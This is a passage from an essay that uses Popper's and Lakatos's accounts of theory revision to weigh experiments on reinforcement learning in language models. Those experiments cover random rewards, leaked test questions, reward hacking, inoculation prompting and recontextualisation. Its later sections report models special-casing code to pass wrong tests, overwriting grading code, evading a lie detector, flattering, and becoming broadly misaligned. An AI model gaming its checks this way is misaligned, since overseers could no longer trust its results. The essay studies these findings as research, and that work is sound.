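In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo objects that none of this shows which hypothesis we ought to blame. Researchers often do find out, and Mayo says they do so by testing the auxiliary separately. Her somewhat pejorative name for Dorling's solution was "Dorling's Homework Problem". Hartmann (2024), who defends Bayesian methods in general, also doubts that the solution would have impressed Imre Lakatos, the philosopher best known for studying how scientists protect their theories.

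The objection is fair about the starting numbers. If two people give the auxiliary probabilities of 0.60 and 0.95, the same failure leaves them at 0.78 and 0.31 for the core. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake, so recalculating won't bring their estimates closer, but testing the auxiliary might. Mayo's separate tests and Dorling's calculation therefore seem more compatible than the dispute suggests, since the tests supply numbers that the calculation needs.

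Google's training error shows why those numbers should come from tests. Before anyone noticed the misplaced penalty, an engineer might well have given the code a 0.95 chance of applying the intended reward, because such code usually works. The engineer would then have wrongly taken the model's growing silence as strong evidence against predicting its behaviour from reward. Recomputing the reward for a few hundred saved attempts would have given a better estimate and probably exposed the mistake.

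## Telling a testable revision from an evasive one

An engineer who blames a failed prediction on a bug in the reward can look for the bug, and may find that there was none. Many other explanations of failed predictions can't be shown wrong this way. Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos both tried to distinguish revisions that improve a theory from those that merely protect it.

### Popper's complaint

Popper accepted that people can save any theory from any observation by adding assumptions. In 1934 he proposed accepting a new assumption only if it makes the theory more testable. A revision that explains away one failure and implies nothing else is *ad hoc*. If a CoastRunners agent finishes the race, the excuse that it can't have found the lagoon is ad hoc unless it comes with a prediction about the training records.

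The rule is harder to apply than it sounds because a revision can look evasive only because nobody has worked out what else it implies. FitzGerald and Lorentz proposed that objects shrink slightly in the direction of their motion, to explain why an experiment had failed to detect the Earth's movement through the ether. Popper used their assumption as an example of an ad hoc one. In 1959 the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that it had other testable consequences, and Popper conceded the point.

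Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, attacks "naive" falsificationism, the view that scientists should eliminate a theory once an observation refutes it. Like Duhem, he pointed out that scientists could instead reject an auxiliary theory, such as the theory of how a radio telescope works. He also thought the naive view was bad history because it makes too many scientists look irrational for keeping hypotheses that, by its standard, they should have recognised as refuted (*Imre Lakatos*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016).

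### Two unseen planets

The discovery of Neptune is the usual example of a good revision. By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this. In September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin observatory, searched near the position Le Verrier had predicted and found Neptune within a degree of it the same night.

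In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts a little with each orbit, and it was shifting about 38 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicted (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). He proposed that one or more small planets lay inside Mercury's orbit. A French amateur soon reported seeing one cross the Sun, and Le Verrier named it Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades but never confirmed a sighting. In 1915 Einstein's general relativity accounted for the extra shift, by then estimated at about 43 arcseconds per century, without a new planet.

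Both revisions kept Newton's laws, dropped the assumption that astronomers knew all the relevant bodies, and gave observers a place to look. Vulcan was therefore not an evasion in 1859. It would have become one if, after each failed search, its defenders had claimed the planet was a little smaller or darker than they had thought and predicted nothing else.

Lakatos drew a further lesson from Mercury. Even if its orbit refuted Newton's theory, he argued, "only Einstein's theory made us reject it".

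### Hard core and protective belt

Lakatos proposed judging a series of theories, which he called a research programme, instead of a single theory. Its *hard core* is the assumptions that researchers in the programme agree to keep, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravitation. Its *protective belt* is the auxiliary assumptions that they revise when a prediction fails. The *negative heuristic* is the rule against blaming the core for the failure. The *positive heuristic* is a plan for developing the belt, which researchers can follow even when no prediction has failed. For example, a Newtonian might begin with one planet and a fixed Sun, then let the Sun move, then add the pull of the other planets.

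A revision makes *theoretical progress* if it predicts something new, and *empirical progress* if some of what it predicts turns out to be true. Proposing Neptune made both kinds of progress, but proposing Vulcan made only theoretical progress because no such planet was found. A programme is *degenerating* if its revisions make neither kind and only explain observations after the fact. Lakatos also counted a revision as ad hoc if it had no connection to the programme's plan, even if it predicted something new.

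This scheme fits predictions from reward fairly well, although it is a reconstruction and not how alignment researchers describe their own work. The core would be the claim that training produces the highest-scoring behaviour when it can. The belt would contain the other assumptions that a prediction from reward needs, such as those about bugs, exploration and training time. Blaming the coin's fixed position for the CoinRun agents' behaviour was progress of both kinds, because it implied that agents trained with the coin in varied places would look for the coin, and they did.

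### What counts as new

"Something new" can mean at least two things. In the simplest sense, a prediction is new if nobody knew the fact when the theory appeared, as with Neptune's position. Mercury's extra shift wasn't new in this sense, because astronomers had known about it for over fifty years when Einstein explained it. Yet most people think the shift supports general relativity.

Elie Zahar, and later John Worrall, therefore proposed that a fact is new for a theory if its author did not use the fact to build it. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity might weaken with distance very slightly faster than Newton thought, and he chose the exponent, about 2.00000016, to give Mercury the right orbit. Mercury's orbit could not support Hall's law, because he would have chosen a different exponent if the orbit had been different. Einstein's equations, by contrast, had no adjustable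 number to fit to Mercury's orbit.

Deborah Mayo objected to using Bayesian arithmetic to divide the blame, and asks instead how *severe* a test was. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the result agrees with it and the test would very probably have given a less favourable result had the hypothesis been false. A new prediction may fail this requirement even if it is correct. For example, someone with a new training method might correctly predict that it will raise a model's score on a mathematics test. If almost anything done to that model would raise its score, the success is no evidence for the method.

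That example is close to what researchers found in 2025.

### Training on coin tosses

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model that the Chinese company Alibaba built for mathematics. They tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, where it began with 49.4% of answers correct. They kept the training set-up fixed and changed only the rule that decided which answers earned a reward of 1:

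| Answers that earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Answers picked by a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Answers with something in the required box | 13.8 |

Nobody was gaming anything here, since a coin toss offers nothing to exploit. But the result is surprising because a random reward contains no information about which answers are right. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of faulty graders and give a simple formula for how much signal survives a grader's random errors:

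$$1 - P(\text{rewards a wrong answer}) - P(\text{rejects a right answer}).$$

For a coin toss this is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. In one experiment they review, the accuracy of a related model, Qwen2.5-7B, still rose from about 5% to 72% on MATH-500 when researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, but the model learned nothing when they reversed half.

Under a coin-toss reward, every policy has the same expected reward, 0.5. The training and performance claims are therefore trivially true, and the forecasting rule can't favour any behaviour over another, so the result refutes none of them. It does undermine researchers' common inference that if a model gets better at what its reward measures, the reward must have caused the improvement. On this model and this test, training with correct rewards raised the score by only 7.7 points more than training with coin-toss rewards.

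Each proposed explanation for the 21.4 points revises a different auxiliary assumption: that only the reward pushes the policy in a particular direction, that the starting model had no strong relevant habit, or that the measurements were sound.

### How much there was to explain

The first step is to check the measurements. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower starting scores than the models' developers or standardised evaluations did. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when properly tested. They suspect that training mainly taught the models to handle the test's format, which better prompting could have achieved.

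The strongest evidence for this comes from Shao and colleagues themselves. They put a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text, before each question. The untrained model's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 68.8%, a gain of 19.4 points, compared with 21.4 from training on random rewards. Not all filler text helped. "Lorem ipsum" raised the share of answers in a readable format only from 78.9% to 84.1%, so formatting alone doesn't seem to explain the gain in accuracy.

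Higher scores for this model on MATH-500 are therefore a poor test of any training method. Shao and colleagues repeated two published methods, one that rewards the majority answer and one that trains on a single example. Both gave large gains on Qwen models and, with few exceptions, none on other model families.

The measurement explanation makes a testable claim about the size of the effect, and the filler text supports it. But it is incomplete. A low starting score leaves room for improvement, but it doesn't explain how coin tosses could move a model in the right direction. The three main explanations try to do that, and they make different predictions:

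| Explanation | Without clipping | On newly written questions | In other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping in the algorithm amplifies existing habits | No average gain | A gain if the habit helps there | A gain only where the dominant habit is a good one |
| The model had seen the test questions | No clear prediction | No gain | A gain only if they had seen the questions too |
| The starting model was strong | A gain | A gain | A gain in other strong models |

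### Clipping

The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of 16 answers to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result $A$ is positive for answers above the average and negative for those below it. When a coin toss decides the rewards, if most of the rewarded answers are right, so are most of the penalised ones, and the effects cancel on average. Coin-toss rewards therefore don't work just because most of the rewarded answers happen to be right.

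The algorithm then makes several updates from the same batch of answers. To stop the policy from moving too far, it limits the ratio $\rho$ between a word fragment's new and old probability:

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big), \qquad \varepsilon = 0.2.$$

The clip function replaces any ratio $\rho$ above 1.2 with 1.2 and any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8. Once $\rho$ exceeds 1.2, a positive $A$ has no further effect, but a negative $A$ still pushes the probability down. Once $\rho$ falls below 0.8, a negative $A$ has no further effect, but a positive $A$ still pushes the probability up. With random rewards, the average push is therefore zero while $\rho$ is between 0.8 and 1.2, downwards above that range and upwards below it.

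Clipping affects common and rare fragments differently. A fragment with a probability of 0.85 would reach the upper limit only at 1.02, which is impossible for a probability, so clipping never pushes it down. A fragment with a probability of 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping therefore makes the model do more of whatever it already tends to do.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to mathematics problems, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy to about 59%, accounting for slightly less than half of the reported gain.

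Several new predictions followed from the explanation, and most came true. If more code causes better answers, other ways of getting the model to write code should help too. Making each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points but lowered it for most models outside the Qwen family. Rewarding only the presence of the word "python" also worked on the Qwen mathematics models and did little for others. However, when the researchers rewarded chosen wrong answers only if they contained no Python, the model still gained as much on MATH-500 as before, so training can evidently bring out useful habits other than writing code.

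The prediction about clipping itself did less well. Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, and on average the gain disappeared. But two of these ways involved an eighth as many updates, which might be why the gain disappeared. The third switched clipping off, and results varied widely between runs. Some runs reached high accuracy by chance, because random pushes cancel on average over many runs but can still move a single run a long way.

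Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject clipping as the source of the gain. They derive an upper bound on how much clipping can change an update, and conclude that under random rewards it provides no meaningful learning signal. They think clipping does make the model's answers less varied and more confident, but that this doesn't guarantee better answers. The two groups disagree less than this suggests, because Shao and colleagues also think that concentrating on existing habits helps only if those habits are good. That is how they explain the failures in Llama and OLMo models.

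In Lakatos's terms, the clipping explanation made theoretical progress and some empirical progress, mostly through its claims about code. Shao and colleagues have become more confident in it. In the first version of their paper, in June 2025, they left the exact mechanism to future work, but in the abstract of their February 2026 revision they offer clipping as the explanation. The evidence that clipping is *necessary* is still fairly weak.

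### Leaked test questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the pretraining data for Qwen models included MATH-500, since the problems and solutions are on the internet. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test released after the Qwen models, Qwen's rate of exact completion fell to zero.

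This was a severe test of whether the model had memorised the questions, because it is hard to see how a model could complete half of the problems word for word without having seen them. The result is much weaker evidence that memorisation explains the effect of random rewards.

Wu and colleagues tested two explanations for why Qwen improves when trained with random rewards. If it improves because it is good at mathematics, it should also improve on questions it has never seen, but not if it improves because it remembers the answers. They wrote a program that generates long arithmetic expressions, and trained the model on expressions with five or ten steps. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and gave at best small gains, which faded as the number of steps went from five to ten.

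The leak explanation led to a risky prediction that came true, so it counts as both theoretical and empirical progress. It also fits an earlier result from Shao and colleagues, who found that the gains largely vanished on the 2025 edition of AIME, a competition whose questions postdate all the models they tested. That result was public before Wu and colleagues wrote, so it is not new in the first sense, but it may be new in Zahar's sense if Wu and colleagues did not use it to form their explanation. However, the competition has only 30 questions, and Shao and colleagues warn that differences below about two points may mean nothing.

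Wu and colleagues conclude that their results "rule out" the explanation from mathematical strength. That conclusion is too strong, because the generated problems are not just newer than those in MATH-500 but also different in kind. They are long calculations with answers such as 6490.42220471333, so a model almost never gets one exactly right, and the researchers had to replace the usual all-or-nothing reward with a graded one. A model that had memorised nothing might gain from random rewards on ordinary word problems but not on these. A more severe test would use new problems that resemble the old ones in style and difficulty.

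Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate on familiar benchmark questions with changed numbers, which it could not do by recalling old answers. But the model stops writing code when the same problem is retold with a different story. It may have learned a way of responding to a familiar type of question, which is between remembering an answer and being good at mathematics.

The leak explanation also depends on clipping more than the contrast between them suggests. Wu and colleagues think that clipping strengthens fragments that are already very probable, and that memorised answers consist of such fragments, so clipping favours those answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this idea by examining how random rewards could switch a model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. This work fits a positive heuristic because it develops the explanation without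 being prompted by a new anomaly.

### A strong starting model

Chen and colleagues offer a third explanation. Random rewards do harm when they reinforce wrong answers or penalise right ones. A model that is usually right gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance, so random rewards harm it less and it is more likely to improve overall. They report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well as Qwen, and conclude that leaked questions can't fully explain the gains.

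The gains in Llama are more useful evidence than the QwQ results, because the Qwen team also made QwQ, which may have been trained on the same test questions. But Shao et al. and Wu et al. both found little or no gain in the Llama models they trained. "Strong" therefore needs a definition that doesn't depend on the outcome, because if a Llama model counts as strong only when it improves, no result could contradict the explanation.

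The mechanism also doesn't explain why a model would improve rather than just suffer less damage. Without clipping, the average push from random rewards is zero for both strong and weak models, so the explanation seems to need another source of improvement, which might be luck, clipping or something else.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found a way to test the part about wrong answers directly. They used OLMo 2, an open model whose developers publish copies saved throughout training. They took one copy from the end of general pretraining and another from slightly later, after some training on more selective, task-focused text. Each copy wrote a set of answers to generated arithmetic word problems, and the researchers assigned random rewards to them. They then trained both copies on exactly the same answers with exactly the same rewards, 16 times for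 each combination:

| Copy that wrote the answers | Copy trained on them | Starting accuracy | Best final accuracy | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 points |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 points |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 points |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 points |

The later copy gained more from the answers than the earlier one did, whichever copy wrote them. The number of rewarded wrong answers was the same for both, so it can't explain the difference. Chen and colleagues' account might still explain why the later copy's answers were better training material.

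In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 points, which accounts for 4.2 points of the 4.5-point average. The other fifteen runs gained an average of less than half a point each. The last row is much better evidence because its average gain would still be about 12 points without its best run.

The researchers generated these problems themselves, so the gains are also evidence that leaked questions aren't the complete explanation. Leaks may still have mattered for Qwen on MATH-500, which is a different model on a different test. The gains also don't suggest that strength alone determines the result. When Mao and colleagues trained twelve copies from the later stage on random rewards, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and exceeded 10 points in only three.

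### Prompts made of random tokens

Mao and colleagues then removed the mathematics problems. In one condition they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and end with a number in a set format, but replaced the problem with random tokens (the word fragments that language models read). In the other, the whole prompt was random tokens. They ran each condition 32 times with random rewards, starting each run from the same copy of OLMo 2, which solved 20.5% of real test problems.

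The best run with the instruction finished at 68.5% accuracy, while every accuracy recorded without it was between 14.5% and 23%. Neither condition included a problem to solve, so memory of particular training questions or a supply of mostly correct answers cannot explain the difference. The best of 32 runs is a poor guide to the typical run, but no run without the instruction came close to it.

Mao and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the starting model and on what the prompt brings out in it. An instruction to do mathematics elicits mathematical habits, and random rewards sometimes strengthen useful ones by chance. They connect this with a model's *reachability*, the highest average performance that a permitted kind of training can reach from that starting point within a fixed budget. Reachability is reasonable to measure, but it can't explain why a model improved, because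 it is defined as how far the model can improve. The claim about the instruction, by contrast, is testable, since it implies that removing the instruction should remove the gain.

The experiment tests a more mundane explanation less severely. The instruction specifies how to present the final answer, and training under it may have taught the model to finish its work and present the answer properly when later given real problems. Mao and colleagues allow that the model may only have learned to produce answers it could already reach in a better way. That explanation would be close to Chandak and colleagues' complaint about formats.

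They also have some evidence that clipping is not essential to the broader pattern. Correct rewards began to help OLMo 2 well before random rewards did. When they trained the copies by imitation, the order was similar. Full worked examples helped earlier, and examples with the numbers hidden had their strongest effect later. Imitation training has no clipping step, but it doesn't use random rewards either, so this is only indirect evidence about why random rewards work.

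We don't yet know whether one explanation covers all these cases. Qwen's gains on MATH-500 could come mostly from memorised questions and a bad starting prompt, while OLMo's gains on arithmetic come from habits that the instruction brings out. Splitting the cases this way is legitimate if researchers specify beforehand which models belong in which group. They could do that for memorised questions with Wu and colleagues' completion test, because they can run it before reinforcement begins.

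It is also unclear whether clipping is needed, because switching it off makes training erratic too. Settling this would take enough runs to estimate an average, with the same number of updates in each condition and a prompt that gives the starting model a fair score. Mao and colleagues suggest testing whether random rewards add any ability by giving the model many attempts at each problem before and after training. If training only makes the model more reliable, the trained model should solve few problems that the original could not solve in, say, a hundred attempts.

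## Gaming that was not rewarded and rewards that were not gamed

Random rewards favour no behaviour over any other, so they can't show that the forecasting rule is wrong. A harder test of the rule is a case where training favours one behaviour and the model moves towards another, or where an exploit would earn reward and the model never adopts it. Researchers have found cases of both, and have also changed what models learn by editing the prompts without changing the reward.

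### Training only on honest answers

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, set out to make a model game its tests without training it on a single example of gaming. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and coding problems that came with a few test cases, one of them wrong. A correct program fails the wrong test, so a model can pass every test only by special-casing that input. The experiment had three steps:

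1. The model answered the problems under an instruction to pass the tests, even by special-casing. It gamed 28% of the time.
2. The researchers drew ten answers to each problem and kept only honest ones. They also searched the results by hand and removed two or three cases of gaming that an automatic judge had missed. This left 146 answers.
3. They deleted the instruction from the prompts and trained the model to reproduce the honest answers, including the reasoning before each program.

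On new problems of the same kind, the model gamed significantly more often than it had before training. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompts, gaming fell.

The reasoning is the likely cause. In half of the 146 answers the model mentioned the test cases, in 32% it said it intended to pass them, and in 20% it pointed out that one was wrong. In some, it considered working around the wrong test but then wrote a correct program. Training on these answers taught the model to think about passing tests when nobody had asked it to.

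Another possible cause is *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs that seem unrelated to it. Researchers expect this to happen mainly between copies of the same model, so Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Gaming rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had gamed a lot to begin with. In every model, though, training without the instruction led to more gaming than training with it, so subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation.

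Nobody has yet isolated the reasoning's contribution, which could be done by training on the programs alone. Several commenters expected most of the effect to vanish without the reasoning, and the researchers agreed that the test would be valuable.

### What supervised training leaves out

This was supervised training on filtered answers, not reinforcement learning, and the difference limits what the result can show about reward. Write $x$ for the ordinary prompt and $g$ for the prompt with the instruction, and let $R(\tau)$ be 1 for an honest answer and 0 for a gamed one. Ignoring the details of sampling, the first update follows

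$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid g)}\big[R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)\big].$$

The policy gradient for the ordinary prompt has the same terms, but it averages over answers that the model gives to $x$. To convert the experiment's average into this one, we would multiply each answer's term by $\pi_\theta(\tau \mid x) / \pi_\theta(\tau \mid g)$. The experiment omits this ratio, which is small for answers full of plans to pass the tests because such answers are much more common under the instruction. Suppose that only 5% of the model's honest answers to the ordinary prompt would have stated an intention to pass the tests (an invented figure). Training then pushed that share towards 32%, whereas rewarding the model's own honest answers would have started from 5%.

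The filter also discards gamed answers without training against them. But in reinforcement learning with a baseline, a gamed attempt that scores zero is usually below average, so the update makes it less probable.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes a coding environment in which Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, could overwrite the tests that graded it. In one set of runs, a perfect detector removed from training every attempt that had earned its reward by gaming. Gaming still rose from about zero to 0.9%. The model sometimes tried to overwrite the tests even when its program was correct, and the detector did not remove those attempts. When the researchers penalised gaming instead of discarding it, the rate stayed near zero. So reinforcement learning can also strengthen gaming that earns nothing, but the effect was small in these runs.

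A model's tendency to game rewards can change without training on graded answers. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discuss this tendency but don't demonstrate it. Some documents increased gaming and others reduced it.

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner show that a model can game its tests without having earned reward for anything similar, contrary to a common assumption. This weakens METR's inference, which took o3's cheating as evidence that o3 had learned to cheat in training. Azarbal et al. still think METR's explanation is likely for deployed models, and that their own mechanism is "almost certainly not" a cause of gaming in those models.

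If we treat the honesty check as the specified reward, GPT-4o-mini's expected reward under the ordinary prompt fell during training. This doesn't contradict the training claim, because that claim covers updates on data that the policy itself generates, and these answers came from the model under a different prompt. It doesn't contradict the performance claim either, because nobody ran reinforcement learning on the check. The motive claim is also unaffected, because a model can learn to think about tests without wanting reward.

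This result does count against the forecasting rule. Anyone who asked which behaviour this training selected would have predicted honesty, but gaming rose. A defender can restrict the rule to reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. That restriction is fair, since a defender can state it beforehand, but it makes the rule less useful because developers often train models on filtered answers before reinforcement learning begins.

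### Who can claim the result

Turner said the experiment supported his 2022 view that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. On this view, selecting honest answers also strengthened whatever thinking came before them, including thoughts about special-casing. Turner had suggested to the others that perfect labels might still produce bad behaviour, though he admits his prediction was less precise than the result.

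Oliver Daniels, a commenter, objected that alignment researchers had, before 2022, widely discussed models that earn high reward for the wrong reasons. Others replied that this case differs from goal misgeneralisation, in which the unintended goal earns reward during training, as running to the wall did in CoinRun. Here, the model learned the habit even though thinking about special-casing did not help it write honest programs.

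Commenters also disagreed about whether the experiment was the first of its kind. One said that researchers had already produced bad behaviour from perfectly labelled training data. Another asked whether those earlier experiments had all tested models in situations unlike training. The reply was that this experiment did too, because the researchers filtered out gamed answers during training but not during testing.

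Turner has a reasonable claim to some credit by the criterion of novelty. His view was three years old, so he can't have built it to fit the result. In Lakatos's terms, it also had a useful positive heuristic, because it gave him a reason to try an experiment that others had not tried. One commenter thought that trying the experiment deserved most of the credit, because many people would have given the right answer a reasonable probability once they heard the set-up.

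The older accounts have a weaker claim. They allow for a model that behaves well in training and badly afterwards, but they give no reason to expect that honest answers would increase gaming on the same kind of problem.

But this was a weak test of Turner's view. The view implies that training strengthens both the suspicious reasoning and the honest program that follows it, but not which effect is larger. Gaming rose in two models and fell in two, and either result is consistent with the view. The view does imply that removing the instruction leads to more gaming than keeping it, and this was true of all four models. But anyone who knows that supervised training teaches a model to imitate whole answers would have predicted that too, whatever they thought about reward.

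Another commenter distinguished two claims that the word "computations" conflates. The first is that training makes a written line of reasoning more common, and the second is that it strengthens the internal process that produced the text. An update tends to make whatever change most easily raises the text's probability, which could mean strengthening a different process. The experiment supports the first claim, while Turner's 2022 essay was closer to the second.

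### Asking for the behaviour you don't want

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner also report that training on honest answers without the instruction to game produced nearly as much gaming as ordinary training on answers that were all examples of gaming. One commenter found this comparison misleading because the ordinary training kept the instruction in its prompts. A model trained that way may learn mainly to follow the instruction.

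Two groups independently developed this effect into a technique called *inoculation prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give the simplest demonstration in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally a model would learn both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt, without changing the answers, and removed it after training, the model answered in English, often in capitals.

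Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to gaming in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained the model Qwen-2-7B on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer. In some runs, the prompts included a request for code that would work only on that test. Models trained with this request later wrote more correct programs and gamed less than models trained without it. With two of the four versions of the request, the model did better than before training, even though every program in its training data gamed the test. Instructions unrelated to gaming were much less effective.

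Tan and colleagues suggest that the request makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. On the logistic curve from the boat example, for example, the push towards an answer with probability $p$ is proportional to $1-p$. If a request raises $p$ from 0.01 to 0.9, the push falls by about 90%.

If this explanation is right, requests that produce more of the unwanted behaviour before training should protect better against it afterwards. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the two in four experiments. But none of their requests made Qwen-2-7B game before training, and some still protected against gaming afterwards. This is some evidence against the explanation but doesn't refute it, because a request could make gaming more likely without producing any observed cases.

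In a discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project said they had changed their mind about why the technique works. The original theory was that a model that games on request is still obedient, so training doesn't make it less obedient. The member now thinks the request makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training creates no pressure to strengthen a cheating persona.

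Part of the effect may not depend on what the request means. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reports that any fixed phrase in the training prompts can tie what a model learns to that phrase, so the learned behaviour weakens when the phrase is absent. But this probably isn't the full explanation. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested the technique against *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of misbehaviour makes a model misbehave much more broadly. In three models with 6.9 billion parameters, relevant prompts reduced the rate of misaligned answers more than placebo prompts did, and strong inoculation cut it from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

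Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculated models can still misbehave when a prompt resembles their training. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that asked for such answers. When they later added the same prompt to unrelated questions, 11.6% of answers were misaligned if the model had trained on its own falsehoods, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. In other experiments, even harmless prompts, such as a request to be truthful, brought the misbehaviour back.

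### Inoculation during reinforcement learning

These experiments used supervised training. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in November 2025 that inoculation prompting also works in reinforcement learning on the company's production coding tasks. Their models learned to game the tasks and then became misaligned in other ways, and inoculation substantially reduced that wider misalignment. The study did not test whether the models gamed less once the prompt was removed.

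The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Gaming was easy to reproduce, but wider misalignment appeared only in some models and tests. To test inoculation, the institute trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model six times, with prompts that ranged from forbidding gaming to requesting it. The model learned to game every time, and soonest when the prompt requested it. The effect on misalignment was unclear, and the highest rates of misalignment on two tests came from runs with inoculation prompts. This doesn't refute Anthropic's result, because the institute tested inoculation on one small model that showed little misalignment for it to prevent. Training also included a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which the institute later suspected of reducing misalignment.

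Other attempts have had mixed results. In the Qwen3-4B environment, models from some inoculated runs rarely gamed once the prompt was removed, while those from others gamed almost every time. The prompt that reduced gaming most also harmed the model's coding most. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) reduced gaming to below 20% on a number puzzle, but the model's honest performance dropped early in training and only partly recovered.

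The reverse treatment shows that a prompt can do little during training. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a run that rewarded gaming, in which a stern warning against it was added partway through. Reward and gaming both dipped but soon rose again.

### Recontextualisation

Inoculation changes the prompt only for training. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, also change the prompt under which the model produces its answers. The model answers under an instruction to behave well. The grader scores the answers as usual, and the model then trains on them as if they had been answers to a prompt that permits misbehaviour. This reverses the honest-answers experiment, where the first prompt was the permissive one:

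| Prompt when the model answers | Prompt when it trains | Gaming afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages gaming | Neutral | Rises, even with honest answers only |
| Neutral | Neutral | Rises if the grader favours gaming |
| Neutral | Encourages gaming | Lower than with ordinary training |
| Discourages gaming | Encourages gaming | Lowest in the coding experiment |

Azarbal and colleagues report that the method reduced four kinds of misbehaviour: writing to satisfy the evaluation criteria even when quality suffered, special-casing code to pass incorrect tests, overwriting the grading code, and flattery. In the experiment on evaluation criteria, a general request to overfit worked better than a description of the specific trick. This suggests developers may not have to foresee every exploit.

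An experiment on lying shows how such results can be misread. Researchers trained a Llama model with a reward that favoured lies that a weak detector missed. Recontextualisation reduced lying, but they later found that random prompts worked about as well. Changing the prompt had pushed the probability ratio outside the clipping range, so many answers no longer contributed to training. The reduced training alone could explain the drop in lying, so the experiment gives no evidence that the meaning of the prompt mattered. Shao and colleagues had also attributed the effect of random rewards to clipping.

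The method also works slightly less well than ordinary training when the reward is good. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training reduced lying from 11.2% to 4.4%, and recontextualised training reduced it to 6.0%.

All these experiments count against the forecasting rule if it is based only on the grader, because the same grader, and sometimes the same answers, led to models that behaved differently under ordinary prompts. A defender could reply that a test without the training prompt doesn't resemble training. This implies that the behaviour should return when the prompt does. Dubiński and colleagues found that wider misbehaviour did return, which gives the reply some independent support. But the forecast then has to account for the prompts as well as the reward.

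The inoculation results do not count against the training and performance claims, which concern scores under training conditions, where inoculated models still learn to game. They slightly weaken support for the motive claim. If training had given a model a general desire for reward, it should keep gaming wherever gaming is rewarded, whether or not a prompt asks for it. However, such a model might also treat the request as a clue about what the grader rewards, and stop gaming when the request is removed.

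### Exploits that training failed to find

Sometimes a model doesn't use an exploit that would raise its reward, even though the exploit is available throughout training. In experiments on learning to cheat, EleutherAI tried many versions of reinforcement learning, chiefly on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to exploit the graders very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. In one run, the measure of gaming rose about five times more slowly than reward, and even this overstated the gaming because the measure also counted honest but faulty programs that a weak grader accepted.

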